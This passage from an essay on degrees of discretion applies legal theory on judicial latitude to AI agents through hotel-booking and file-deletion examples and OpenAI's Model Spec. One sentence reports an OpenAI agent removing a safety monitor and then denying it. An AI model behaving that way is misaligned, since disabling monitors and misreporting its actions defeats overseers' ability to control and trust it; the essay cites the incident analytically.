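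Without that addition, the case still fits the footnote. The sergeant is bound not to take Ellis and free to choose between the other two, and he doesn't disobey even a little by taking Dunn. If Clark had served thirteen years, he would probably still not be the only permitted choice, though with thirty years he might be. With a different pair of men, a single extra year might be enough to rule one of them out. In both cases the sergeant may choose between two men, so the number of permitted choices doesn't show how close he is to having only one.

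## What the degrees are degrees of

When people say that one person has more discretion than another, they may mean that the person has more permitted options. They may also mean that the options differ more in their effects, that the standards give weaker guidance about which to prefer, or that competent people disagree more about what the standards require. Or they may mean that the person can act on a wider range of reasons or faces lighter review afterward. These differences often occur together, but any of them can occur without the rest.

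### Three instructions and twenty hotels

Suppose an AI agent has to book one of twenty hotels for a woman attending a conference. Instruction A is to book a hotel within a mile of the conference for less than $500. Eight very similar hotels qualify, and they cost between $450 and $470 for the stay. Instruction B is to book a hotel with a swimming pool. Only two hotels have one, and they cost $600 and $1,000. Instruction C is to book the most suitable hotel.

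A permits four times as many hotels as B. But under A the agent's choice can cost the traveler at most an extra $20, while under B it can cost her an extra $400. If having more discretion means having more power over what happens to her, the agent has more of it under B.

The size of a permitted set can also be given in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Each bit corresponds to a yes-or-no question that halves the list. A leaves the agent eight hotels, or 3 bits, and B leaves it two, or 1 bit. Bits rank permitted sets in the same order as a simple count, but they are easier to combine. Under A, if the agent may also choose freely among four flights, its 3 bits for the hotel and 2 bits for the flight add up to 5 bits, or 32 possible trips.

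Both ways of measuring depend on what counts as an option. Suppose each of the eight hotels under A has 50 free rooms, and each of the two under B has 500. If the options are rooms, A permits 400 and B permits 1,000, which reverses the ranking. Dworkin raised a similar problem for Raz's scale of specificity. Counting hotels seems reasonable here, because the traveler doesn't care which of several identical rooms she gets. But then even a simple count relies on a view about which differences matter.

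C is harder to measure. Perhaps one hotel really is the most suitable, in which case C permits only that one. Suppose, though, that ten careful people who know the traveler well each say which hotel C requires. Four name the Alder, three the Birch, two the Cedar and one the Dune. Entropy, a measure from information theory, can describe how widely their answers are spread. To calculate it, take the share p of people who gave each answer, multiply p by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, and add up the results:

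0.4 log₂(1/0.4) + 0.3 log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1)
≈ 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.85 bits

If all ten people had named the same hotel, the entropy would be zero. An even split among four hotels would give 2 bits.

The table assumes that C has one right answer and that everyone agrees about which hotels A and B permit.

| Instruction | Permitted hotels | Size of the permitted set in bits | Largest price difference among permitted hotels | Entropy of answers about what the instruction requires |
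|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near the conference, under $500 | 8 | 3 | $20 | 0 |
| B: has a swimming pool | 2 | 1 | $400 | 0 |
| C: the most suitable | 1 | 0 | $0 | 1.85 |

A leaves the most discretion if we count permitted hotels, B if we compare prices, and C if we look at disagreement. The 3 bits for A measure the range of hotels the instruction permits, while the 1.85 bits for C measure how much ten people's answers varied, so we can't rank C between A and B just because 1.85 lies between 1 and 3. If the same ten people carried out A and all booked the cheapest hotel, the entropy of their bookings would be zero, even though A permits any of the eight.

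Entropy also has limits as a measure of disagreement. It is unstable with only ten people. If the person who named the Dune switched to the Alder, entropy would fall from 1.85 bits to about 1.49. It also ignores how much the effects of the answers differ, so a split between two nearly identical hotels counts the same as a split between a hostel and a luxury hotel. It also depends on who is asked. Ten runs of one AI model might agree only because they share a tendency from training.

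### Guidance and admissible reasons

An authority can guide a choice without removing any option. If the traveler adds to instruction A that she prefers a quiet street, all eight hotels remain permitted, but the agent now has a reason to favor some of them.

In English civil courts, guidance has greatly narrowed some powers without any change in their wording. By statute, most civil cases go to a judge alone unless the court "in its discretion" orders a jury. Bingham, an English appeal judge, recounts in *The Discretion of the Judge* how Lord Denning worried in *Ward v. James* that some judges would order juries and others would refuse them in similar cases, so the Court of Appeal set out the considerations that should normally decide the matter. Jury trials then disappeared from civil cases, apart from the few types for which the statute specifically provides them. Bingham thought guidance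 had also narrowed many other powers that look wide on paper, and some of it comes close to ruling options out. For example, a judge has full power to decide who pays the costs of a lawsuit, but if she doesn't make the loser pay, she has to show a good reason or an appeal court will presume that she made a mistake.

More detailed standards don't always give more guidance. Christie compares two editions of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under the 1938 edition, people had to pay for harm caused by their activity, however careful they had been, if the activity necessarily involved a serious risk and was not in common use. The 1977 edition listed six factors, including whether the activity suited its location and how valuable it was to the community. Courts were to give each factor the weight it merited on the facts. Christie objected that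 this gave courts no method of weighting the factors and let them justify an enormous range of decisions.

Christie pointed out that a Maryland court had treated a neighborhood gas station with leaking tanks as abnormally dangerous, while an Oregon court had not. This is only weak evidence, because courts had also stretched the older test. California judges decided that fumigation was not in common use because few people did it, although many buildings needed it. Still, Christie's general point is plausible, since six factors without fixed weights guide a judge less than a test with two questions does.

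An authority can also limit the reasons a person may act on. Christie thought this was the real difference between judges and legislators, because legislators are allowed to consider many more things, such as a daughter's advice. Legislators don't always have more options, since some legislative votes are foregone conclusions and some lawsuits could be decided either way.

His best example is jury selection. In an American trial, each side may remove a certain number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use these challenges to remove people because of their race. If the circumstances suggest that a prosecutor has done so, he must give a neutral explanation. After *Batson*, a prosecutor has as many challenges as before and may still remove any particular person for some other reason, but he may no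 longer choose on the basis of race. Christie doubted that the rule would achieve much, since a lawyer can make up an acceptable explanation. But that is a problem of enforcement, and a prosecutor who lies about his reasons has still broken the rule.

The agent could face a similar limit if the traveler told it to ignore any commission the hotels pay. It could still book any of the eight hotels that A permits, but it couldn't choose one for its commission. Cravens (2010), in *Judging Discretion*, notes that in some areas of law, a decision's legitimacy depends on the reasoning behind it as well as the outcome. A measure based only on outcomes will miss this kind of limit.

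### Accountability and the smallest choices

For Christie, whether a person has discretion at all depends on whether they are accountable to someone, not on any of these differences. He imagines a man who tells his friends for years that he must marry someone beautiful, intelligent and rich, then marries a woman who is none of these. His friends may call the choice irrational by his own standards, but they can't accuse him of abusing his discretion, because he doesn't answer to them for it.

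On this view, accountability is a condition for having discretion, not a measure of how much one has. Christie thought the two were connected in practice, because people who can supervise someone closely tend to narrow that person's choices. But a supervisor could watch every booking the agent makes and still let it choose any of the twenty hotels.

Christie was also impatient with attempts to find the point where discretion ends. Even an official who only fills in forms can choose between a ballpoint and a fountain pen, and someone might criticize the choice. In a footnote, he called the question of how confined a choice must be before it involves no discretion "not worth pursuing". A graded account can accept this, because people can compare the heights of two hills without deciding how low a hill can be. Christie compared degrees of freedom himself when he said that a legislator has less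 freedom on an issue if well-organized voters threaten to remove him over it.

A lawyer may still need a threshold for discretion if a rule applies only to discretionary decisions. The rule's purpose should help set that threshold, and trivial choices, such as which pen an official uses, will rarely matter.

### Rosenberg on the right to be wrong

Review is a separate issue because it concerns what happens after a decision. Rosenberg's *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion* (1975), a talk to federal appeal judges, distinguishes two uses of the word "discretion". A judge has primary discretion when no rules of law constrain her decision. She has secondary discretion when appeal courts will let her decision stand even if they think it is wrong.

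A person can have a lot of secondary discretion and no primary discretion. Christie retells one of Rosenberg's examples, the 1961 football game between Syracuse and Notre Dame. Notre Dame missed a field goal as time ran out, but the officials penalized Syracuse for a foul and allowed another kick, which won the game 17–15. Under the rules, the foul could not extend the game, because Notre Dame no longer had possession once the ball was kicked. So the officials had no permission to allow the second kick, but the result stood.

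Secondary discretion resembles Dworkin's second weak sense of discretion, in which an official has the final word. Dworkin described it as something an official either has or lacks, but Rosenberg graded it by how much error an appeal court will tolerate.

His Grade A gives a trial judge's decision almost complete protection on appeal. In *Skidmore v. Baltimore & Ohio* (1948), a jury awarded an injured railroad worker $30,000. The railroad had asked the trial judge to make the jurors answer specific questions instead of just saying who won, and he had refused. All three appeal judges thought he should have agreed. One of them, the legal realist Jerome Frank, attacked the practice of asking juries only for a general verdict. But Frank upheld the decision, saying the trial judge could refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever".

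Trial judges get somewhat less protection when they decide whether to order a new trial. Rosenberg assigned Grade B to the discretion of an Ohio judge who ordered one because he disagreed with the jury about whether the plaintiff had been careless. The state's highest court said that a lower appeal court should not have reversed the judge merely because it disagreed with him. In another case, a blind man with a white cane walked up to the table of a plaintiff who had lost one eye, whispered to the plaintiff's lawyer and left. The lawyer then reminded the jury that his client would be totally blind if he lost the other eye. The trial judge let the case continue, but the appeal court found an abuse of discretion.

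The case at the bottom of the scale involved a company that was watering down imported scotch for export on a boat in New York harbor. The company asked a court to declare that it didn't need a distiller's license, and the court refused to rule either way. New York's highest court agreed that this decision was discretionary, but reversed it because it found the lower court's reason "untenable". Rosenberg complained that this amounted to treating the decision like an ordinary question of law.

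### Why review is not permission

A judge can have latitude on review even when the question plainly has a correct answer. In a case that Rosenberg describes, a railroad worker named Barrett won $12,500 after claiming that an injury had left him with a permanent, uncontrollable twitch of the head. The railroad later filmed him for at least two hours without the twitch. The twitch returned when he learned he was being watched, and stopped again once the time for requesting a new trial had passed. The trial judge still found no fraud. The appeal court upheld that finding, but said it would also have upheld a finding of fraud. The judge's job was to determine whether Barrett had in fact deceived the court, so at most one of those findings could be correct.

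Bingham refused to call fact-finding discretionary, because a judge who weighs conflicting testimony has to decide where the truth lies, much as a historian does. Appeal courts defer to her because she saw the witnesses, not because she may pick the account she likes. Bingham kept "discretion" for a later stage, when the judge has settled the facts and the law and must decide what it would be fair to order.

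So Dworkin could accept all of Rosenberg's grades. They show that protection from reversal comes in degrees, and he could say that the trial judge's duty is the same at every grade. But review can also change what judges have a duty to do. A federal rule lets trial judges grant a jury to someone who asked for one too late. Rosenberg found that for years appeal courts upheld trial judges whichever way they ruled on these requests. In explaining why, the appeal courts gradually settled on two considerations, whether the delay was excusable and whether a jury would harm the other side. Rosenberg compared a judge's discretion to a pasture from which appeal courts occasionally fence off a corner. Iowa's supreme court did this in a case where a juror had toured the county poor farm and eaten lunch with the defendant, who ran it. The trial judge was satisfied that no harm had resulted, but the supreme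 court required a new trial because the jury had to be above suspicion.

Yablon (1990) argues in *Justifying the Judge's Hunch* that the philosophers' questions about discretion and the lawyers' questions about review can't be answered separately. The history of the late jury requests partly supports him, since deference gave appeal courts time to work out what the standards should be. But the football game shows that the two kinds of discretion are still different, even if each affects the other over time.

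### From a continuum to a few named standards

Appeal courts don't normally announce how much error they will tolerate on a continuous scale. They name a standard of review. According to Peters (2009), in *The Meaning, Measure, and Misuse of Standards of Review*, commentators have counted up to thirty of these in American courts, but many are variations on four:

- **De novo:** the appeal court decides the question afresh, usually a question of law.
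- **Clearly erroneous:** the court accepts findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.
- **Substantial evidence:** the court accepts findings of fact that substantial evidence supports.
- **Abuse of discretion:** the court accepts a decision unless the judge has, for instance, acted arbitrarily or irrationally.

Peters says that most writers place the four standards of review on an imaginary spectrum, with de novo review at one end and review for abuse of discretion, the most deferential, at the other.

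Courts have practical reasons for using a few named standards. A shared standard makes different judges more likely to approach similar cases the same way. It also helps a losing party decide whether an appeal is worth the money.

However, the names match the underlying differences badly. Some distinctions between them are too fine. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court could find no case, apart from the one before it, in which a court had conceded that choosing between the "clearly erroneous" and "substantial evidence" standards would change the result. Some names are also too broad. Cravens quotes a federal appeals court's 1986 remark that "abuse of discretion" covers a family of standards that differ greatly in strictness, and most of Rosenberg's grades come under that one name. Rosenberg thought a trial judge could learn nothing from the phrase, and compared it to the grunts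 his college roommate made while shadowboxing.

Courts can also change the number of standards. Canada's Supreme Court used to have two deferential standards for reviewing the decisions of public agencies. It merged them in *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008), which *Substantive Review in Appellate Courts since Dunsmuir* describes as an attempt at a more coherent and workable framework. The number of named standards is thus partly a matter of convenience, and is weak evidence of how many degrees of deference there are.

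Kunsch raises a deeper problem with the spectrum in *Standard of Review (State and Federal)*, arguing that the standards developed separately and measure different things. "Substantial evidence" concerns the evidence in the record, "abuse of discretion" concerns what the judge did or failed to do, "de novo" concerns how the appeal court may proceed, and "clearly erroneous" describes an overall impression. Kunsch accepts that some standards can be ranked, since a court applying "clearly erroneous" has less freedom to reverse than one deciding de novo, but concludes that "a continuum of standards cannot be constructed."

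This is probably too strong as a claim about results. If researchers sent the same appeals to many panels under each standard, they could rank the standards by how often the panels reversed. But Kunsch is right that such a ranking wouldn't show that the standards measure one thing. The ranking would also depend on which appeals the researchers chose, because a decision might rest on little evidence but a careful process, or on plenty of evidence but a careless process.

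### Does disagreement measure anything but doubt?

Entropy is the easiest measure in the hotel example to attack. If C requires the agent to book the one most suitable hotel, at least six of the ten people are wrong. Their disagreement shows that the question is hard, but it doesn't permit the agent to choose freely among the four hotels they named. Dworkin made the same objection to Raz. An instruction to book the hotel with the most bricks might also produce a wide spread of answers, but it would leave the agent little discretion.

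The best reply is to drop the claim that entropy measures permission and say instead that it measures how much the result depends on who carries out the instruction. If the traveler gives instruction C to one of the ten people at random, she may end up in any of four hotels, whether or not one of them is the right answer. She has handed over more of the decision than if all ten would have named the Alder. This dependence matters to anyone deciding whether to write a longer instruction. Lord Denning had a similar concern when he gave judges guidance about juries.

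Disagreement can also be a good reason for a reviewer not to interfere. Bingham quotes Lord Diplock, who said that some decisions involve considerations "upon which opinions of individual judges may reasonably differ", and that an appeal court should not replace the judge's view of them with its own. In child custody cases, for example, often no arrangement is satisfactory, so appeal judges can't be confident that the one they prefer is better than the one the trial judge chose. By contrast, the traveler could check the brick-counting agent's answer by having someone count again.

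But this reply connects disagreement only with lighter review. Bingham took Diplock's quotation marks around "discretion" to mean that Diplock was not talking about discretion proper.

Disagreement may sometimes be evidence of permission, but a tally of first choices doesn't show when. Asking each of the ten people which hotels they would accept as complying with C would be more useful. If everyone listed the same four, they would apparently be reading C as an instruction to book any suitable enough hotel, and the permitted set would contain four hotels, or 2 bits. If everyone listed only their first choice, the same tally would reflect disagreement about the one right answer. Even identical lists would not be conclusive, since all ten people could be misreading C.

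Judges disagree about this as well. Evans, in *Dunsmuir*, contrasts two views on Canada's Supreme Court of how often a statute has more than one reasonable meaning. Justice Rosalie Abella thought a wide range of reasonable outcomes was normal, while Justice Michael Moldaver thought it was exceptional. They could look at the same divided opinions about a statute and disagree about how much it leaves open.

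### When two cases can be ranked

Discretion can therefore come in degrees without all cases lying on a single scale. People can still rank two cases when one involves at least as much discretion in every respect and more in at least one. Suppose instruction D permits ten hotels, including every hotel that A or B permits, with prices from $450 to $1,000. Everyone agrees on which ten they are, and the guidance, admissible reasons and review are the same for A, B and D. D leaves more discretion than either A or B because it permits more hotels and a wider range of prices. D can't be ranked against C this way because people disagree more about what C requires.

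A and B can't be ranked against each other in this way either. They are like Clark and Dunn, the two soldiers with different kinds of experience, while D is like a soldier with more of both. Sometimes agents can't be ranked even in a single respect. If one agent is forbidden to consider a hotel's commission and another is forbidden to consider its owner's nationality, neither has a wider range of admissible reasons, because each is allowed to use a reason that the other isn't.

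Someone who knows why they are comparing two instructions can often say which leaves more discretion. A traveler on a tight budget should care most about price, so for her purposes B leaves the agent more discretion than A. A company that wants its employees to stay together should care about the number of possible hotels. If it sends the same instruction to fifty agents, A could scatter its employees across eight hotels, and B across only two.

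## How far instructions and implied norms fix an AI agent's choice

A traveler can usually cancel a badly chosen hotel, but an AI agent that deletes a file may have destroyed it for good. Suppose Maya, who runs a small design studio, gives an agent access to a folder she shares with her colleagues. It contains ten files:

- three drafts of a brochure that went to print three years ago
- the only copy of a signed contract with a client, also three years old and still in force
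- two spare copies of the studio's logo, the original of which sits in another folder
- Maya's own notes from two meetings last year
- a report that her colleague Ben is halfway through writing
- the current price list, which everyone uses

The agent can delete or keep each of the ten files, so it could leave the folder in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, not counting moves or renames. How many of these it is allowed to choose depends on Maya's instructions and the implied norms of a shared office.

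### One folder, five instructions

Suppose Maya writes "delete the listed files" and lists the three brochure drafts. Her instruction allows only one outcome, in which those drafts are deleted and the other seven files are untouched. Implied norms add no further limits, since nobody wants the drafts, and the agent can choose only trivial things, such as which draft to delete first. The norms would matter if her list contained a mistake. For example, if it also included the contract, a careful assistant would ask whether she meant to delete it.

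If a file's age is the time since anyone last changed it, "Delete files older than two years" also allows only one state when read literally, with both the drafts and the contract deleted. But ordinary business practice rules out destroying the only copy of a contract in force, and Maya probably wasn't thinking of the contract when she picked two years. That still leaves a single state, though it differs from the one her words describe. The agent should delete the drafts and ask her about the contract.

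If Maya writes "delete what is no longer needed", the agent must keep whatever is needed and delete the rest, but her instruction doesn't specify whose needs count. She has no use for Ben's report, but Ben does. In a shared folder, everyone's needs normally count, so the agent should keep the report, the price list and the contract. It can delete the drafts and the spare logos. Maya may or may not want her notes from two meetings again. The agent could keep both sets of notes, either one or neither, which makes four candidate states. It may be free to choose among them, or the instruction may require one of them.

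The instruction "Tidy the folder" doesn't mention deletion. An empty folder is tidy, so the words alone permit all 1,024 states, provided the agent puts any remaining files in order. Implied norms exclude nearly all of them, because people who ask for tidying expect to find their files afterward. Deleting an exact copy of a logo is arguably part of tidying, but old drafts can go into a subfolder instead. On that view the agent may keep both spare logos, delete either one, or delete both, which leaves four states. It can also arrange the files in many ways, such as by client, year or type.

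Finally, Maya might write "do as you like with it", wording that excludes nothing. But Ben's report isn't hers to give away, her colleagues rely on the price list, and a casual phrase is poor evidence that she would accept losing the contract. If implied norms protect only these three files, the agent may delete or keep each of the other seven, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 permitted states.

The table counts only which files survive, not how the agent arranges them.

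| Instruction | States the words permit | States left after implied norms |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the listed files | 1 | 1 |
| Delete files older than two years | 1 | 1, but a different one |
| Delete what is no longer needed | Depends on whose needs count | 1 to 4 |
| Tidy the folder | 1,024 | 4 |
| Do as you like with it | 1,024 | 128 |

On any sensible count, the wording alone misstates the agent's discretion, though people could dispute some of these numbers, for instance by denying that tidying includes deleting duplicates. The wording makes tidying the folder look as open as doing anything with it, which overstates the number of permitted states by a factor of 256. For the two-year cut-off, the wording permits the right number of states but picks out the wrong one. An agent that followed the words would destroy the contract, and the words exclude the state it should choose. So implied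 norms don't always just remove options that the words allow.

### What model specifications add

A developer can turn some of these implied norms into written standards. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for help cleaning up her email by unsubscribing from newsletters she doesn't read and deleting old promotional messages. OpenAI counts starting to delete in bulk as a violation. In the approved response, the agent offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them. By this standard, an agent told to delete everything older than two years should perhaps check with Maya even about the brochure drafts. If she has listed the drafts herself, the agent has less reason to check.

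The same version describes how an agent and a user can agree in advance on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to book a whole business trip to London, and the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books anything. It must then keep to the agreed limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. Similarly, if Maya told an agent to do as it liked, it could propose to sort the files by client and delete nothing. Once she agreed, it would have much less discretion.

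The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the October 2026 Model Spec with the August version. The ranking of instructions is unchanged. OpenAI's own rules form the top two levels. No instruction in a conversation can override Root principles, and OpenAI can vary System principles between products or age groups. The lower levels are, in order, Developer principles, User principles (which only explicit instructions can override), and Guidelines.

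Some Root principles are fixed limits that take little judgment to apply. A new one requires the model to cooperate when authorized people monitor it, correct it, replace it or shut it down, and to pause or stop work when told to. An agent told to stop halfway through sorting the folder must do so, even if a half-sorted folder is more confusing than a messy one. Another Root provision, which Mowshowitz quotes, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. So an agent may not use a suspicion that Maya's studio is a simulation as a reason to delete the contract. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against delegating a forbidden act to get around the prohibition, which would cover asking a second agent to delete the contract.

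The provision on side effects, now a User principle, requires more weighing. According to 日本時事新聞, the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people more than social norms accept. "Do as you like with it" is explicit but not specific, so it doesn't cover the contract. If Maya wrote that she knew the contract was the only copy and wanted it gone, that would probably be enough. But no formula determines when a burden goes far beyond what a request implies, and losing two pages of meeting notes might or might not count.

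Whether anyone can override a provision is separate from how much judgment it takes to apply. The 2025 version included a duty to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their letter. It put this duty at Root level, where nobody can switch it off, but applying it takes a great deal of judgment. In contrast, the August 2026 version had a style rule about using Markdown, a simple system for formatting text. Applying such a rule takes almost no judgment, yet OpenAI said in March 2026 that context alone can displace style defaults. The October revision dropped the Markdown rule and most other style rules, deliberately leaving those details to users' preferences.

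Most of the document consists of defaults. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can still change most rules, and that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. In March, OpenAI explained that it wrote so many defaults because a detailed policy replaces many separate judgment calls and reduces variation between similar requests, which makes the model's behavior easier to predict. It added that models often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". This could mean that there is no correct answer, or that there is one and people disagree about it. Dworkin would insist on distinguishing the two, but either is a good reason to write a default.

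KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new text of OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If Maya has told an agent to keep every file, it may not delete her notes, even if earlier conversations suggest that she hates clutter.

Sometimes an agent should ask the user before acting. KIberblick describes an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details. In another example, from 日本時事新聞, a user once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI classes both ordering it straight away and flatly refusing as violations. In the approved reply, the model asks whether she means to make an exception or wants to wait before deciding. The standard therefore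 doesn't let the agent choose between ordering and refusing until she answers.

These examples are less helpful in close cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The examples make it fairly clear that an agent should ask about the contract, but not whether it should interrupt Maya about two sets of year-old notes. The 2025 version also warned against asking for confirmation too often, because this could train users to approve everything automatically.

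Anthropic calls the model specification for Claude, its AI model, a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI's document still consists of principles and rules of action, and the contrast may have widened with the October revision. A model trained toward a good character may have no more discretion than one trained to follow rules. A considerate person wouldn't delete Ben's report either, for example. A description of a character may exclude as many options as a list of rules does, though it is harder to tell in advance which ones.

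### The argument for a graded account

The folder example suggests an argument for applying a graded account to AI agents:

1. The standards that govern agents' tasks differ in how much they exclude.
2. The binary account groups together tasks that differ greatly in this respect.
3. A description that separates such tasks says more about how far the standards fix what an agent does.
4. So a graded account describes this better than the binary account does.

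Standards clearly differ in how much they exclude. An agent told to do as it likes may choose any state it could choose if told to tidy the folder, along with 124 others, so the first instruction clearly leaves more open. Other pairs are harder to compare. Deleting the three listed drafts produces a state that isn't among the four permitted for tidying, so the only reason to say that the list leaves less open is that it permits fewer states, one compared with four.

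How the binary account groups the five instructions depends on which of Dworkin's definitions of strong discretion it uses. Under the 1967 definition, the agent never has strong discretion over what to delete, because some standard governs deletion under every instruction, provided that Maya's implied norms count as standards she has set. Under the 1972 definition, an agent has strong discretion whenever it has no duty to make a particular decision. The agent then lacks strong discretion when told to delete the listed files, but has it both when told to tidy the folder and when told to do as it likes, even though tidying permits only four states and doing as it likes permits 128.

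A defender of Dworkin can answer by going through the files one at a time, as his footnote on limited discretion suggests. The agent is bound on eight files and free on two when told to tidy the folder, but bound on only three and free on seven when told to do as it likes. This separates the cases using only yes-or-no answers, but they now differ in the number of files on which the agent is free, which is a matter of degree.

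Whether a graded description of an agent's discretion is more useful than a yes or no depends on who needs it. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to write a longer instruction. Learning that the agent isn't completely bound hardly helps her, but if she learns that it may delete seven of her ten files, she may well spend another minute writing. Ben cares only about his report, so a yes or no is enough for him. Even Maya would be better off with a list of the seven files than with the number, but the number is a useful summary, especially for someone with ten thousand files who won't read the list.

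The argument therefore supports the claim that an agent can have more or less discretion over a task, but it doesn't show that a single standard can bind more or less tightly. OpenAI's levels of authority don't show this either. They determine how easily someone can set a standard aside. Context can displace a Guideline, but nothing in a conversation can displace a Root principle. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had the model collect all the instructions that might be relevant, discard those that conflict with a higher one or that a later one replaces, and follow the rest. By the time the agent acts, then, each standard either applies or has been discarded.

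### Disobedience, training and vague instructions

One objection to treating discretion as a matter of degree is that people mostly want a yes or no answer about whether an agent disobeyed. If an agent deletes Ben's report while tidying, hearing that the agent had moderate discretion doesn't help him. OpenAI seems to hold a similar view. In March it said that someone who reads its rules should be able to write a response that another reader would recognize as clearly following or breaking them, apart from some judgment calls in borderline cases.

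A graded account can accept this, because it can measure the size of the permitted set and still treat each state as either in it or out. The objection would succeed only against an account that made disobedience itself a matter of degree. A reviewer needs to know whether each of the agent's actions was permitted. Someone who writes instructions also has reason to care about the size of the set, because the larger it is, the less they can predict what an obedient agent will do.

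Another objection is that a strong habit can look like a tight standard, as it could with the realists' judges. An agent might sort a hundred similar folders by year although nobody told it to. It may also fail to do what a standard requires. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that its later GPT-5 models, which have since been replaced, scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec. The specification is still binding when a model departs from it. Constantin mentions that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This is evidence about the agent's reliability, not about whether it was free to remove the monitor.

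The distinction between standards and habits is less obvious for an AI model than for a judge, because the same company writes the model's standards and shapes its habits. OpenAI doesn't treat training a model to do something, such as sort by year, as equivalent to instructing it to. It calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and regards it as a serious bug if training accidentally teaches behavior that conflicts with the document. It also says that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The developer may not know about or want a habit of this kind, so the habit can't be a standard merely because training produced it.

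The objection from vagueness is harder to answer. The instruction "Delete what is no longer needed" is vague, but it may still require one result. Suppose the notes from one meeting record a discount that Maya promised a client, and the notes from the other record only what everyone ordered for lunch. A careful agent that read both would keep the first and delete the second. The four candidate states would then have reflected only the agent's ignorance, as Dworkin said of judges who haven't finished their research.

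This shows that discretion should be measured by everything that bears on the task, including its purpose and what the agent can learn from the files, and not just by how vague the words are. Measured this way, a vague instruction can leave no discretion at all. A standard of caution can also settle the choice while leaving open whether the user needs something. Under the 2025 version, agents were to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding when a user's goals are unclear. If that rules out deleting anything whose value is in doubt, an agent that can't tell whether Maya needs her notes has to keep them.

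Unlike a judge interpreting an old statute, an agent can often ask the user what an instruction meant. If Maya answers, the agent no longer has to judge what she would have wanted. If asking is impractical or she is asleep, it still has to decide, and it may not know whether its instruction permits one state or four. Because the agent can be uncertain how much discretion it has, the graded account is less useful to it at that moment than to Maya when she writes the instruction.

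### Who is responsible for the agent's choice

The less a user specifies, the more responsible the model's developer may seem for the result. OpenAI's division of work, as reported by Newsroom America, suggests this view. OpenAI writes the specification, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, application developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. A user who tells the agent exactly which files to delete has made the choice herself, but if she only tells it to tidy the folder, its training largely determines which arrangement she gets.

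Fault also depends on whether the agent stayed within the set of actions it was permitted to take. Suppose Maya tells an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes Ben's report. She didn't permit that and had no particular reason to expect it. The fault probably lies with the company that trained the model, or with the application's maker if the application let the agent delete files permanently, without a recycle bin. This would be equally true if Maya's instruction had been much narrower and the agent had deleted the report anyway.

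Suppose the agent sorts everything by year, which was permitted, and Ben can't find his report before a meeting with a client. The agent's training explains why it chose years over clients. But the developer knew nothing about Ben or his meeting, while Maya knew about both and could have told the agent to leave his files where they were. By giving the agent more latitude, she did less to select this result but accepted a wider range of results in advance. A vaguer instruction can therefore make both the user and the developer more responsible, so it seems wrong to picture responsibility as a fixed amount that passes from the user to the developer as the instruction gets vaguer.

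The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger when the same choice recurs across many users. If a model sorts files by year for a million users and this regularly hides files that people need, the developer is much better placed to notice and correct the pattern than any one user, who sees only one folder. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" about what to do when nobody has stated a preference. A company that chooses the guess for everyone should answer for whether it is reasonable, even if every user could have overridden it.

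OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the specification. This warning gives users a reason to keep backups, but it can't shift all the responsibility to them, because Maya can't know which of her requests the model will mishandle. KIberblick says that only use will show how well the models follow the specification.

Requiring explicit and specific permission also affects who is responsible for the outcome. If Maya confirms that she wants the contract deleted and knows it is the only copy, she can hardly blame the developer when the client later disputes the terms. She can't accept the loss of Ben's report in the same way. If she told the agent to delete that too, Ben would have a complaint against her, and perhaps against the developer whose model destroyed a colleague's work without checking.

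Blame needs a threshold even if latitude is a matter of degree. Many consequences of blame, such as apologizing, paying compensation or withdrawing a product, are things people either do or don't do, so there has to be a point at which they become due. If blame increased with latitude from zero, everyone who had ever given an open instruction would be slightly to blame for whatever followed, even results nobody could have foreseen. People also need to know in advance how to avoid blame. A sensible threshold would be whether someone took reasonable care, given how bad the possible loss was and how easily anyone could reverse it. Asking an agent to tidy a folder that the studio backs up every night meets that standard, but asking it to tidy the only copy of the studio's accounts may not.

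Degrees can still matter once someone has passed the threshold for fault. Courts in many places divide damages by percentage between parties who were both at fault, but a party must be at fault before it bears a share. The latitude an agent is given is relevant to whether someone is at fault and to how large their share is, but it determines neither. Maya could let an agent do as it likes with a folder of spare copies without being at fault. She would be careless to tell it to delete files older than two years from a folder she hadn't checked, even though that instruction leaves the agent almost no choice.

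## Experiments on the latitude that written instructions and principles leave

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure how much latitude written instructions and principles leave to AI models and to the people who train them. Most give the same text to many readers, or vary the text, and record how much the results differ. Results can differ because the text permits more than one, because readers disagree about what it requires, or because a single model answers inconsistently when nothing relevant has changed. An experiment's design determines which of these it measures.

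### How annotators' choices train a model

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the annotators whose judgments developers use to train language models. An annotator, either a person or another model, sees a prompt with two possible responses and picks the better one. The paper calls the latitude in this choice "alignment discretion" and compares annotators with judges as Hart and Dworkin described them.

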